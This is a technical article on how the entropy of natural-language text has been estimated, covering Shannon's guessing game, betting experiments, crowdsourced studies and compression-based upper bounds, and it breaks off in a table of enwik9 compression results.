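# Estimates of the irreducible entropy of natural language text

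## What the entropy of text means and how it is measured

The entropy of a body of text is the average uncertainty about its next letter or word that remains for a predictor making the best possible use of everything before it. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Much of English is easy to predict. A "u" nearly always follows a "q", and most readers can guess the end of a stock phrase. But nobody can work out a whole novel from its first page, so some uncertainty should remain even for the best predictor. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters.

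AI forecasters care about the entropy of text because language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and the entropy is the lowest loss they can reach on text they have not seen. Some forecasters predict when AI will reach a given level of ability by estimating when the loss will fall to a chosen value, or to within a chosen distance of the entropy, and their dates change when the entropy estimate changes.

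### Surprise and entropy

If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, that symbol's surprise is −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one with probability 1 carries none. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so taking logarithms makes their surprises add.

Entropy is the average surprise when the predictor uses the true probabilities. If a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits of surprise and tails carries −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits per toss. A fair coin has a higher entropy, exactly 1 bit, because tails on the biased coin is too rare to make up for the low surprise of heads.

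Three years before the estimate for English, Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, had given the general formula:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest requirements: small changes in the probabilities make small changes in the measure, more equally likely options mean more uncertainty, and breaking one choice into two successive choices leaves the total the same. The entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For 26 letters and a space that maximum is about 4.75 bits.

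Entropy also limits how far a message can be compressed. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a race of eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Numbering the horses in binary takes 3 bits per race. A code can instead make each horse's codeword as long as the surprise of its winning, which is 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits for the first four horses and 6 bits for each of the others. This code averages 2 bits per race, which is exactly the entropy, and no decodable code has a shorter average.

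### The entropy rate

Letters in a text depend on one another, so the uncertainty about the next letter depends on how many previous letters the predictor can see. Shannon describes a toy source with three letters. The letter after an *a* is *b* with probability 1/3 or *c* with probability 2/3, and the letter after a *b* or *c* is always *a*, so a typical stretch is *abacacac*. Given only how often each letter occurs, the uncertainty is 1.46 bits per letter. Seeing the previous letter as well reduces this to 0.92 bits after an *a* and zero after a *b* or *c*, an average of 0.46 bits. Seeing earlier letters doesn't reduce it further, because the next letter depends only on the last one.

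English has no such short memory. From tables of letter frequencies, Shannon computed 4.03 bits per character with no context, 3.32 with one preceding character and about 3.1 with two, counting the space as a character. Write F(N) for the average uncertainty about a symbol when the predictor knows the N − 1 symbols before it. The entropy rate is the limit of F(N) as N grows without end:

H = lim F(N) as N → ∞

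The sequence can only fall or stay level, because more context never raises a perfect predictor's average uncertainty. It can still raise uncertainty at particular points in a text. The first letter of a new word is harder to guess than the last letter of the previous one, and people in Shannon's experiments made most of their errors at the start of words and syllables.

The entropy of a block of N symbols, divided by N, falls to the same limit more slowly, because the average includes the first symbols of each block, which have little text before them to predict from. A language model's loss is usually this kind of average, taken over every position from the start of a passage to the end of the model's context window. It is therefore higher than the loss at the last position, even for a model that uses the preceding text as well as possible.

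The definition does not determine where the sequence levels off. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, still lists whether the entropy rate of natural language is above zero as an open question. Whatever the answer, the cross-entropy of a predictor with a limited context cannot fall below the entropy of the text given that much context.

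### Why a model's score is an upper bound

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text. What anyone can measure is the average surprise of some model when it meets real text, and this is the model's cross-entropy loss. Let p stand for the true probabilities and q for the model's. Symbols turn up with the frequencies p, and each one carries the surprise −log q, so the average is

H(p, q) = −Σ p log q

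Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The first part is the entropy. The second is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the extra surprise per symbol from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. In words:

cross-entropy loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text

The KL divergence cannot be negative. For any positive number x, the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1. Setting x to q/p, multiplying by p and summing gives Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p), and the right-hand side is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The left-hand side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is zero or more, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

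For the biased coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits per toss, of which 0.47 is the coin's entropy and 0.17 comes from the model's error. An overconfident model that gives heads 99% has a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits, because each tails carries more than 6 bits of surprise.

The same identity holds at every position in a text, given what came before, so it also holds for the average. Any predictor's long-run score on a kind of text is therefore at least as high as the entropy of that text. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) based their measurement on this inequality in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They also connected it to compression. Arithmetic coding turns any model's probabilities into a code whose length for a whole text is within two bits of the model's total surprise. Loss in bits and code length are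 practically equal, so a compression program yields an upper bound just as a language model does.

The bound requires a long test sample and a model built without knowledge of that sample. The sample must be long because the inequality concerns averages, and a few hundred letters may happen to be easy to predict. Brown and colleagues point out that a model built with knowledge of the sample could give it probability one and everything else zero, for a score of 0 bits. Even restricting their model to the characters that occur in the test text would have lowered its cross-entropy noticeably. The second condition is hard to meet for models trained on much of the internet, because their training data may include the test text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, therefore included time-stamped BBC news articles among their test texts. Articles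 published after a model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data.

A model's loss does not by itself give a lower bound on the entropy of text. A loss of 1 bit per character could mean that the entropy is 1 bit and the model is perfect, or that the entropy is 0.3 bits and the model misses 0.7 bits of structure. The digits of π are an extreme example. Anyone who does not recognise them can do no better than give each digit a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 3.32 bits per digit, but a short program can compute every digit, so the true uncertainty is zero.

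If a model's loss matches the entropy of the probabilities it assigns, the model is about as uncertain as its errors warrant, but it may still have missed structure in the text. Scheibner and colleagues compared the two quantities for four language models and found close agreement at long contexts for three of them. They caution that a very good approximation to the true distribution would produce such agreement, but that other things could too. In the π example, a predictor that gives every digit a probability of one tenth has an entropy and a loss of 3.32 bits per digit, even though it has found none of the structure in the digits. A lower bound on the entropy of text therefore requires some further argument or assumption. Shannon's lower figure, for example, rests on a proof about an ideal guesser.

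### Bits, nats, tokens and perplexity

Published losses come in several units. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, while natural logarithms, which machine-learning work mostly uses, give nats. Dividing a figure in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits, so one nat is about 1.443 bits. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008), for instance, restates 1.3 bits per letter as 0.90 nats and adds that at that rate a hundred pages of English would compress to 27.

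Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, or *e* raised to the loss in nats. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. The fair coin has a perplexity of 2, and the 90/10 coin has one of about 1.38. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018), the lowest perplexity any model can reach is 2 raised to the entropy rate, provided the language behaves as the theory assumes.

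Measurements differ in their unit of text as well as their unit of uncertainty. Modern language models predict tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and different models use different tokenizers. A model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Perplexity magnifies the difference. If a model's loss is 1 bit per character, its perplexity is 2 per character but 16 per four-character token. This is why *N-gram Language Models* says that two models' perplexities are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical.

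Converting to bits per character removes most of the trouble:

bits per character = nats per token ÷ 0.693 ÷ characters per token

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on a text where tokens average 4 characters. Dividing 2.0 by 0.693 gives 2.89 bits per token, and dividing again by 4 gives 0.72 bits per character.

Converting nats per token to bits per character requires the average number of characters per token, measured for the tokenizer and text in hand. Across four models and nine collections of English text, Scheibner and colleagues found averages from 3.59 characters per token, on poetry, to 4.79, on web pages. Over that range, 2.0 nats per token converts to between 0.80 and 0.60 bits per character. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 short stories from the online forum Reddit.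 They took a token as 3 to 4 characters and judged the result consistent with about 1 bit per character, though that rough ratio gives a range of 0.92 to 1.23. The constants that researchers fit in scaling laws, including the one from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, are also in nats per token and need the same conversion before they can be compared with Shannon's per-letter estimates.

A language model can often produce the same string from more than one sequence of tokens. For example, "bedrock" can be one token or "bed" followed by "rock". The string's full probability is the sum over all these sequences, but in practice people score only one. Brown and colleagues observed that this leaves out some probability, which slightly overstates the surprise, so the result is still an upper bound on the entropy.

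### The assumption of a stationary, ergodic source

The theory treats text as the output of a random process that is stationary and ergodic. A process is stationary if the probability of any string is the same at every position. It is ergodic if every sufficiently long sample shows each string at the same relative frequency, a property Shannon described as, roughly, statistical homogeneity. For such a process, by the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, the average surprise along one long text, under the true probabilities, converges to the entropy rate, so there is no need to average over all the texts that might have been written.

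Real text has neither property. The opening of an article differs from the rest, and the subjects people write about change over the years. For example, Brown and colleagues tested a vocabulary of 293,181 spellings, drawn from dictionaries, lists of names and other sources, on American prose printed in 1961. The vocabulary did not include the name "Khrushchev", which occurred 68 times in that prose.

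Dębowski (2017) uses a thought experiment to argue against ergodicity in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*. A reader picks a book at random from a library and counts how often its keywords appear. A book with many instances of "bijection" is about mathematics, and one with many instances of "fossil" is about palaeontology. If the book continued on its topic forever, its keyword frequencies would never approach the common average for all books that ergodicity requires.

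Shannon called this a "mixed" source. A random choice at the start selects one of several component sources, which then produces the whole text. In an invented example, a fifth of all texts are children's stories at 0.6 bits per character and the rest are poems at 1.1. The mixture has an entropy rate of 1.0 bits per character, but the rate measured on a single text approaches either 0.6 or 1.1 as the text gets longer.

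The upper-bound argument still holds despite most of these problems. It needs only a definite collection of texts and a definite rule for drawing passages from it, because the KL divergence is non-negative for any probabilities. Scheibner and colleagues applied the argument to C4, a large public collection of web pages, averaging over 30,000 separate passages instead of following one endless text as the textbook method does. Their result is an upper bound on the entropy of passages drawn from C4 at each context length.

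"The entropy of English" always means the entropy of some body of text, in some alphabet, given some amount of context. The alphabet affects the result. Shannon's figure from word frequencies is 2.62 bits per letter if spaces are ignored and 2.14 if they are counted, since a space after a known word adds almost no information and so lowers the average. The choice of text matters much more. Shannon placed Basic English, with its 850 words, at one extreme of English prose and *Finnegans Wake* at the other. Zhong and colleagues found that entropy rates rise from children's stories through fiction to modern poetry. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) expresses doubt that there is a single correct probability distribution for texts in a natural language, in which case there would be no single entropy to find.

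A difference in loss between two kinds of text is hard to interpret because the loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's KL divergence. In tests by Scheibner and colleagues, models needed markedly more bits per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia articles. The researchers could not tell whether this was because poems have higher entropy or because the models had trained on less verse, which would raise the KL divergence.

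## People guessing and betting on the next letter

For much of the twentieth century, English speakers were the best available predictors of English text. Shannon based his 1951 estimate on people's guesses because published letter statistics covered only very short contexts.

### Letter and word tables

Shannon computed his figures for zero, one and two characters of context from printed frequency tables, which stopped at three-letter sequences. The three-letter table also left out sequences that cross a word boundary, such as the WOW in "two words", so he estimated their frequencies with a rough formula.

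Word frequencies capture slightly longer patterns. "The" makes up about 7.1% of the words in English text and "of" about 3.4%, and the nth most common word has a frequency of very roughly 0.1/n. Shannon ended the list at rank 8,727, where he took the frequencies to add up to one, and calculated 11.82 bits per word. At an average of 4.5 letters per word, this gives his 2.62 bits per letter. The calculation is wrong, because frequencies of 0.1/n add up to one only at about rank 12,370. Ending the list there gives about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 bits per letter. For regularities spanning up to eight letters, Shannon estimated about 2.3 bits per letter, partly by extrapolating the letter series.

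### The guessing game

Tables like these don't capture what a reader gains from following a sentence. Shannon's new method used what speakers know about their language. He chose a passage the player had not seen and asked for the next character, which could be any of 26 letters or a space. In the simplest version, the player made one guess and then learned the correct character. One player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly this way.

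Suppose the experimenter writes a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every miss. The result has far fewer letters than the passage but contains the same information. Shannon explained why by imagining an identical twin of the player, who would make exactly the same guesses. The twin could rebuild the whole passage from this record alone, because the twin's own guess is correct at every dash.

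In the version of the guessing game used to estimate entropy, the player keeps guessing until the letter is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one sample of 102 characters, the player needed one guess for 79 characters and more than five for eight. An identical twin who guesses exactly as the player does could rebuild the text from these numbers, so they have the same entropy as the text. They are also much easier to analyse, since most of them are 1.

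For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters each from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The player worked through each sample from its beginning and could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. In a similar test, the player knew 100 letters before each guess. The first guess was right 36 times in 100 with two letters of context, between 58 and 72 times with seven to fourteen letters, and 80 times with 100 letters. Shannon also had the player guess from the end of a passage towards its start. The entropy is the same in both directions. Guessing backwards felt much harder, but the number of correct first guesses fell only from 70 to 66.

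### From guess counts to an upper bound

Let qᵢ be the share of letters that the player finds on guess number i. Shannon's upper bound is the entropy of these shares:

F(N) ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A predictor could copy the player's order of guesses and always give the first guess probability q₁, the second guess q₂, and so on. Its average surprise would equal this sum, and no predictor's average surprise can be below the entropy. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the entropy however badly the player guesses, provided the sample is large enough to measure the shares.

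With 100 letters of context, the player found 80 letters on the first guess, 7 on the second, 3 on the fourth, 4 on the fifth, 2 on the sixth, and one each on the seventh, ninth, twelfth and fourteenth. The 80 first guesses contribute −0.80 × log₂ 0.80 = 0.26 bits to the sum, and the 7 second guesses contribute 0.27. The other 13 letters contribute 0.72 bits, more than half the total of 1.24. Shannon smoothed the small counts before applying the formula and published 1.3.

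This bound is loose because the imaginary predictor is equally confident at every position. In a language with only two letters, for example, a player's first guess would be right 75% of the time if every letter were a 75/25 gamble, or if half the letters were certain and the other half were fair coin tosses. The guess counts would be identical, but the entropy would be 0.81 bits per letter in the first case and would average 0.5 bits in the second.

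### The lower bound and the ideal guesser

Shannon's lower bound is the entropy in the case most favourable to the predictor, where every letter is either certain or an even choice among some number of options:

F(N) ≥ Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

The term i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) is the share of letters with exactly i equally likely options, and log₂ i is the entropy of such a choice. Under the formula, half the letters in the two-letter language are certain and half are coin tosses, which gives an entropy of 0.5 bits per letter.

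The formula requires shares that never increase from one guess to the next, so the counts for the 100 letters must be sorted from largest to smallest: 80, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. They then break up as follows.

| Equally likely options | Share of letters | Entropy of the choice (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.58 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.00 | 0.08 |
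| 5 | 5% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 9% | 3.17 | 0.29 |

The contributions add up to 0.59 bits, close to the 0.6 Shannon published from his smoothed counts. The options at a given point in real text are seldom equally likely, but any decreasing set of probabilities is a mixture of sets of equally likely options. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, so the true value for an ideal guesser is at or above the formula's result.

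An ideal guesser always names the letters in order of their true probability. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that players of Shannon's game only have to give their best prediction, so treating their guesses as a ranking by probability is an extra assumption. A player who ranks letters badly can push the lower figure above the true entropy. For example, if the text were the digits of π and the player did not recognise them, the player would need each number of guesses from one to ten about equally often. The formula for the lower figure would then give 3.32 bits per digit, although the true entropy is zero.

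Shannon acknowledged that he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor. He argued that real letter choices are far from even, and that the true entropy is therefore well above the formula's result for such a predictor. By his rough, unpublished calculations, this margin more than made up for the mistakes of human players.

Shannon's upper bound shows sampling error, because it rose and fell between 1.7 and 2.3 bits for contexts of seven to fourteen letters, whereas a perfect predictor's bounds can only fall as the context grows. The drop to 1.3 bits with 100 letters of context is based on 100 guessed letters, and so is the range that some AI forecasts later took as a target for training loss. According to Scheibner and colleagues, Shannon thought his results were approaching a plateau at about that context length, though he also wrote that structure in paragraphs and chapters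 might lower the entropy further. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) recounts that the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the same points in 1990 and concluded that the entropy rate is zero.

### Mahoney's simulated game

More guesses of the same kind would not close the gap between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to work out where in that range the entropy lies.

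He began by smoothing Shannon's 100-letter counts differently, averaging each count with the counts for guess numbers from half to twice its own. This gives some probability to guess numbers that never occurred in the data. The bounds became 0.68 and 1.43 bits, compared with 0.65 and 1.24 for the raw counts in their original order. The treatment of a few rare events therefore changes the upper bound by almost 0.2 bits.

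Mahoney then had a compression program play the game. The program gives every possible next character a probability, so its loss is known exactly. Sorting the characters by probability also shows how many guesses the program would have needed to reach the right one. Mahoney could therefore calculate both of Shannon's bounds for the program and see where its actual loss fell between them.

On the first 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the loss was 3.03 bits per character, 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one. Over the full 731,361 characters, it was 2.06 bits, 62% of the way. On *Alice in Wonderland*, lengthening the program's context from one character to five lowered the loss from 86% of the way between the bounds to 66%. Mahoney suggested that with a better predictor, some letters become nearly certain while others, such as those at the start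 of a word, stay hard to predict. That resembles the mixture of certainties and coin tosses for which the lower bound is exact.

He assumed that for human players the figure would be below 60%. On that assumption he put the entropy of English below 1.0 bits per character using Shannon's published range, or below 1.1 using his own smoothed one. (The exact products are 1.02 and 1.13.)

This is a long extrapolation. The program saw only five characters of context, and its best loss was nearly 2 bits, far from human performance. On *Alice*, the downward trend had already stopped between four and five characters. The simulation also estimates the program's loss, which includes the program's own errors. The same reasoning applied to a person estimates the loss that person would have if they could state their probabilities exactly, and the entropy of the text could be lower.

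### Betting on the next letter

People can state probabilities by placing bets. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, gave each player an imaginary sum of money to divide among the 27 possible next characters. The stake on the correct character paid 27 for 1, and the player lost the rest. A player who spreads the money evenly always ends the round with the amount they started with. One who puts 60% on the correct character multiplies the money by 27 × 0.6, or 16.2.

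Starting from one unit and staking the shares b₁, b₂ and so on on the letters that turn out to be correct, a player has after n letters

Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

average surprise = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

The average surprise is the cross-entropy of the player's bets, so the player's winnings give an upper bound on the entropy. By the same formula, the player's money grows fastest in the long run when the average surprise is lowest, which happens when the share staked on each letter equals its probability. A player who thinks "e" has a 60% chance and stakes all their money on it will lose everything the first time another letter appears.

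Cover and King proved that the betting estimate converges to the true entropy if the player knows the true probabilities, and otherwise settles at or above it. Guess counts lack this property because Shannon's upper and lower bounds remain separate however long the game lasts, except in degenerate cases.

Twelve players bet on the same 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Over 75 characters, a result of 1.29 would turn one unit of money into more than 10⁷⁸, and a result of 1.90 would turn it into about 10⁶⁴. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) describes another experiment, in which two players bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and scored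 1.26 and 1.30 bits per character.

Cover and King also pooled the twelve players by taking a weighted average of their bets, which gave 1.25 bits per character, lower than any of the twelve managed alone. Suppose one player stakes 80% on the correct letter and another stakes 20%. Their surprises are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, while an equal pool stakes 50%, for a surprise of 1 bit. If the players swap roles at the next letter, each averages 1.32 bits over the two letters and the pool averages 1. Pooling helps because a confident mistake adds many bits to a player's average, and different people tend to make such mistakes at different places.

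A simpler kind of pooling gains less. If the twelve players each manage a twelfth of a common fund and never share money, the fund ends with at least a twelfth of what the best player would have made with all of it. Over 75 characters, this adds at most log₂ 12 ÷ 75, or 0.05 bits per character, to the best player's 1.29. The total is 1.34, the figure that Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, quotes for the experiment.

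Betting has its own source of error because, as Mahoney notes, people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, which raises the estimate. A player who is certain of the next letter but still spreads 10% of the money over the other 26 loses 0.15 bits each time.

The passage was also very short, with only 75 characters from a single sentence. Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, tested how much the choice of sentence could matter by taking 75-character pieces of five Jane Austen sentences and measuring how far each repeated strings from more than two million characters of earlier text. The estimates varied from 1.25 to 1.84 bits per character, almost as much as those for Cover and King's players. Teahan and Cleary found that their compression program needed 1.73 bits per character on Cover and King's passage but 1.49 on the last chapter of the same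 book. They also quote the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek, who objected that Shannon's text was much too short and doubted that any sample could be shown to represent English.

### 683 people on Mechanical Turk

Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people. They say Shannon had relied on a single player, his wife. Ren's group had also tried Cover and King's betting method, but most participants gave up before finishing because they had to set 27 separate odds for every letter.

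The text was 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging 151 characters, in capital letters and without punctuation. Participants started at the beginning of a sentence and guessed each character until they got it right. The total number of guesses could not exceed the number of characters in the sentence, so few people reached the end. The researchers had about 1,950 predictions at each context length up to 70 characters, compared with Shannon's 100. The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20% for the opening character to nearly 80% at 100 characters. This supports Shannon's finding that people use long contexts. A smaller study in 1998 had disputed that finding after seeing no gain beyond 32 characters.

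The lowest upper bound that Ren and colleagues measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, at position 70. They then fitted a curve to the bounds at different context lengths and extended it to unlimited context, which gave 1.39.

Ren and colleagues tested how the number of players' sessions affects the estimate by repeatedly drawing random subsets of their data and calculating the entropy from each. With 100 sessions per subset, the estimates averaged 1.34 bits, and the middle 90% ran from 1.12 to 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, they averaged 1.41 and ran from 1.38 to 1.44. Small samples therefore give estimates that are noisy and, on average, too low. Letters that take 15 or 20 guesses add a lot to the entropy but are rare enough for a small sample to miss. In Shannon's 100-letter test, 13 letters accounted for more than half the total, so a few more or fewer hard letters would have changed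 his upper bound noticeably. Ren and colleagues conclude that his 1.3 may be lower than the formula would give on a larger sample.

Their final estimate, 1.22 bits per character, is nevertheless lower than Shannon's. They reasoned that the entropy depends on the best possible prediction, so careless players should not count, and they based the estimate on only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character.

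This selection weakens the estimate as an upper bound. A session may have few guesses because the player was skilled, but also because the player was lucky, the sentences were easy or, possibly, the player searched for the text online, which the researchers could not prevent. The researchers also used the test results to choose which predictors to keep, which the upper-bound argument does not allow. The 1.41 estimate from all sessions does not have this problem, but it includes guesses from people who were not trying hard.

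In a later experiment, the estimate depended heavily on the cut-off. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, recruited 184 volunteers to guess letters in Ukrainian news sentences, with the first 70 characters visible. After removing 30 suspiciously good sessions, they calculated an upper bound of 1.83 bits per character from the rest. The bound fell to 1.38 when they dropped the worst half of the sessions, to their published figure of 1.20 when they dropped the worst 65%, and to 0.33 when they dropped the worst 90%. They chose 65% partly because it gave one of the narrowest confidence intervals, and partly because they thought volunteers were less committed than paid workers. That left 4,869 predictions over 41 positions, or about 120 per position, which is well within the range where Ren and colleagues found underestimates.

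### How much of the figure is human error

Cover and King's twelve players bet on identical text, so the 0.61-bit gap between the best and the worst must come from the players. The experiment can't separate even the best player's error from the entropy of the passage. Other guessing studies that Ren and colleagues review also found differences between players. Two players in 1968 reached 1.63 and 1.67 bits per character with 100 letters of context, and eight players in 1998 ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 with 32 letters. Shannon's estimate of 1.3 came from an unusually good player, a lucky sample, or both.

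Language models now indicate how large the human error can be. Lavreniuk and colleagues scored several on the same Ukrainian articles, published after the models' training data ended. The best, a version of Google's Gemma with 27 billion parameters, needed 0.72 bits per character, about half a bit less than the human upper bound of 1.20. Human error doesn't explain all of that difference, because the models assign a probability to each token, whereas guess counts don't record the player's confidence. The models also saw capitals and punctuation that the human players did not. But if a model can reach 0.72, the entropy of these articles is no higher than that, and the human bound is well above it.

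Lavreniuk and colleagues also report a human lower bound of 0.60 bits, and they take the closeness of some models to it as a sign that the models had overfitted to news writing. That inference does not follow. Their formula, Σ qᵢ log₂ i, is not the one Shannon proved, and it gives smaller values. On Shannon's 100-letter counts in decreasing order, it gives 0.36 bits, while his formula gives 0.59. The bigger problem is that a lower bound calculated from human guesses holds for the text only if the humans guess ideally. According to Teahan and Cleary, Cover and King made the same objection to Shannon's 0.6, calling it a "lower bound to an upper bound". A model that predicts better than people could score below either bound without overfitting.

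## Upper bounds from compression programs and statistical models

Even the largest guessing experiment collected fewer than 200,000 guesses, while a computer program can assign a probability to every character in a text of any length. Since 1992 the upper bounds from such programs have fallen from 1.75 bits per character to below 1, although they were measured on different texts. Some of the lowest figures come from models that had probably trained on the test text.

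### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding represents a whole text as an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals the probability that the predictor gives to the text.

Suppose a predictor for a three-letter alphabet always assigns probabilities of 0.6 to *a*, 0.3 to *b* and 0.1 to *c*. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so *a* gets 0 to 0.6, *b* gets 0.6 to 0.9 and *c* gets 0.9 to 1. To encode *aba*, it keeps the part for the first letter, divides that part in the same proportions, and repeats for each remaining letter.

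| Letter | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.18 |
| *a* | 0.36 to 0.468 | 0.108 |

The compressed file only has to identify the last interval. The binary digits 0110 are enough, because every number whose binary expansion starts 0.0110 lies between 0.375 and 0.4375, which is inside that interval. The surprise of *aba* is −log₂ 0.108, or 3.21 bits, and its code takes 4 bits. The unlikely text *ccc* ends in an interval of width 0.001, and its code takes 10 bits.

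The decoder uses the same predictor. The number 0.375 falls in the part for *a*, so the first letter is *a*. Within that part it falls between 0.36 and 0.54, so the second letter is *b*. The decoder finds the third letter in the same way. The file also needs a length or an end marker so that the decoder stops in the right place. In a real compressor, the probabilities change at every step because the predictor uses the preceding text. The decoder has already recovered that text, so it can compute the same probabilities, just as the identical twin in Shannon's thought experiment would make the same guesses.

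Conversely, a compressor that encodes a text in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, and for any decodable code these probabilities add up to at most one. The upper-bound argument therefore applies to any lossless compressor, even one designed without probabilities in mind. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) used these implied probabilities to generate text with gzip, a compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. Barry gave it some Shakespeare and a prompt, then searched for the continuation that compressed best. The result mixed real phrases with broken words.

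### Word triples and letter contexts

In 1992, Brown and colleagues used a model that predicts each word from the two words before it. They trained it on 583 million words from 18 sources. About a third of the words came from the news agency United Press International, and the rest included the proceedings of the Canadian parliament and depositions from a court case involving IBM. They tested the model on the Brown Corpus, named after Brown University, which contains 5.96 million characters from 500 documents.

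The model counts how often each word followed a given pair of words in the training text. Many pairs are rare or absent there, so it calculates the next word's probability as a weighted average of four estimates: one based on the pair, one on the pair's second word alone, one on the next word's overall frequency, and a constant. The estimate based on the pair usually gets more weight the more often the pair occurred in training.

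The resulting upper bound was 1.75 bits per character. Encoding the sequence of words accounted for 1.61 bits, spelling out words missing from the vocabulary for 0.08, capitalization for 0.04 and spacing for 0.02. On the same corpus, a code with one fixed codeword per character used 4.46 bits per character, and the standard Unix compression program used 4.43.

Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predict English better than their model does. One weakness of the model is that it does not adapt to the text it is predicting. It encodes an unknown word one character at a time, treating all 95 printable characters as equally likely, which takes 6.57 bits per character. The ten letters of "Khrushchev" therefore take about 66 bits at every occurrence, from the first to the 68th. The researchers suggested that a model that adapts to the earlier part of the corpus would predict the rest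 better.

Prediction by partial matching (PPM) adapts in this way. It counts which characters have followed each short string so far. To predict the character after "thei", for example, it combines the counts for "thei" with those for shorter strings such as "hei" and "ei". It predicts badly at the start of a text because it has no counts yet.

In the 1990s, people often quoted a PPM result of about 2.4 bits per character for Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, far above Shannon's estimate of 1.3. Teahan and Cleary found that much of the gap came from unequal conditions. Shannon's subjects chose among 27 characters, and reducing a text to those characters improved compression by about 10%. The usual electronic copy of Hardy's novel contained typing errors, and correcting them improved compression by another 3%. Shannon's source, *Jefferson the Virginian*, was also easier to predict.

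The largest gain came from training. Teahan and Cleary scanned all six volumes of Malone's biography of Jefferson and tested PPM on the last chapter of the first volume, which is 46,137 characters long. Without prior training, PPM used 2.40 bits per character. After training on 6.4 million characters from the rest of the biography, it used 1.60. Replacing common letter pairs with single symbols reduced this to 1.49, and adding 3.3 million characters of Jefferson's own writings to the training text reduced it to 1.46. Adding the Brown Corpus instead reduced it only to 1.48, although the corpus is considerably larger.

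Teahan and Cleary doubted that character-based models could improve dramatically, because such models had no access to the meaning of a text. Neural networks that predict small pieces of text have since achieved results far below 1.46 bits per character, though on other texts.

### The Wikipedia contests

Results on different books are hard to compare, so later contests used a common file. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006, plus the size of the decompression program. The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter sponsors, pays for new records on the same file. It originally used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, shows the enwik8 record falling from 18.3 million bytes in 2006 to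 15.3 million in 2017, or from 1.47 to 1.22 bits per byte.

The table lists some results for enwik9, counting the size of the decompression program. Most characters in the file take one byte, so bits per byte are close to bits per character.

| Program | Method | Total bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322,630,796 | 2.58 |
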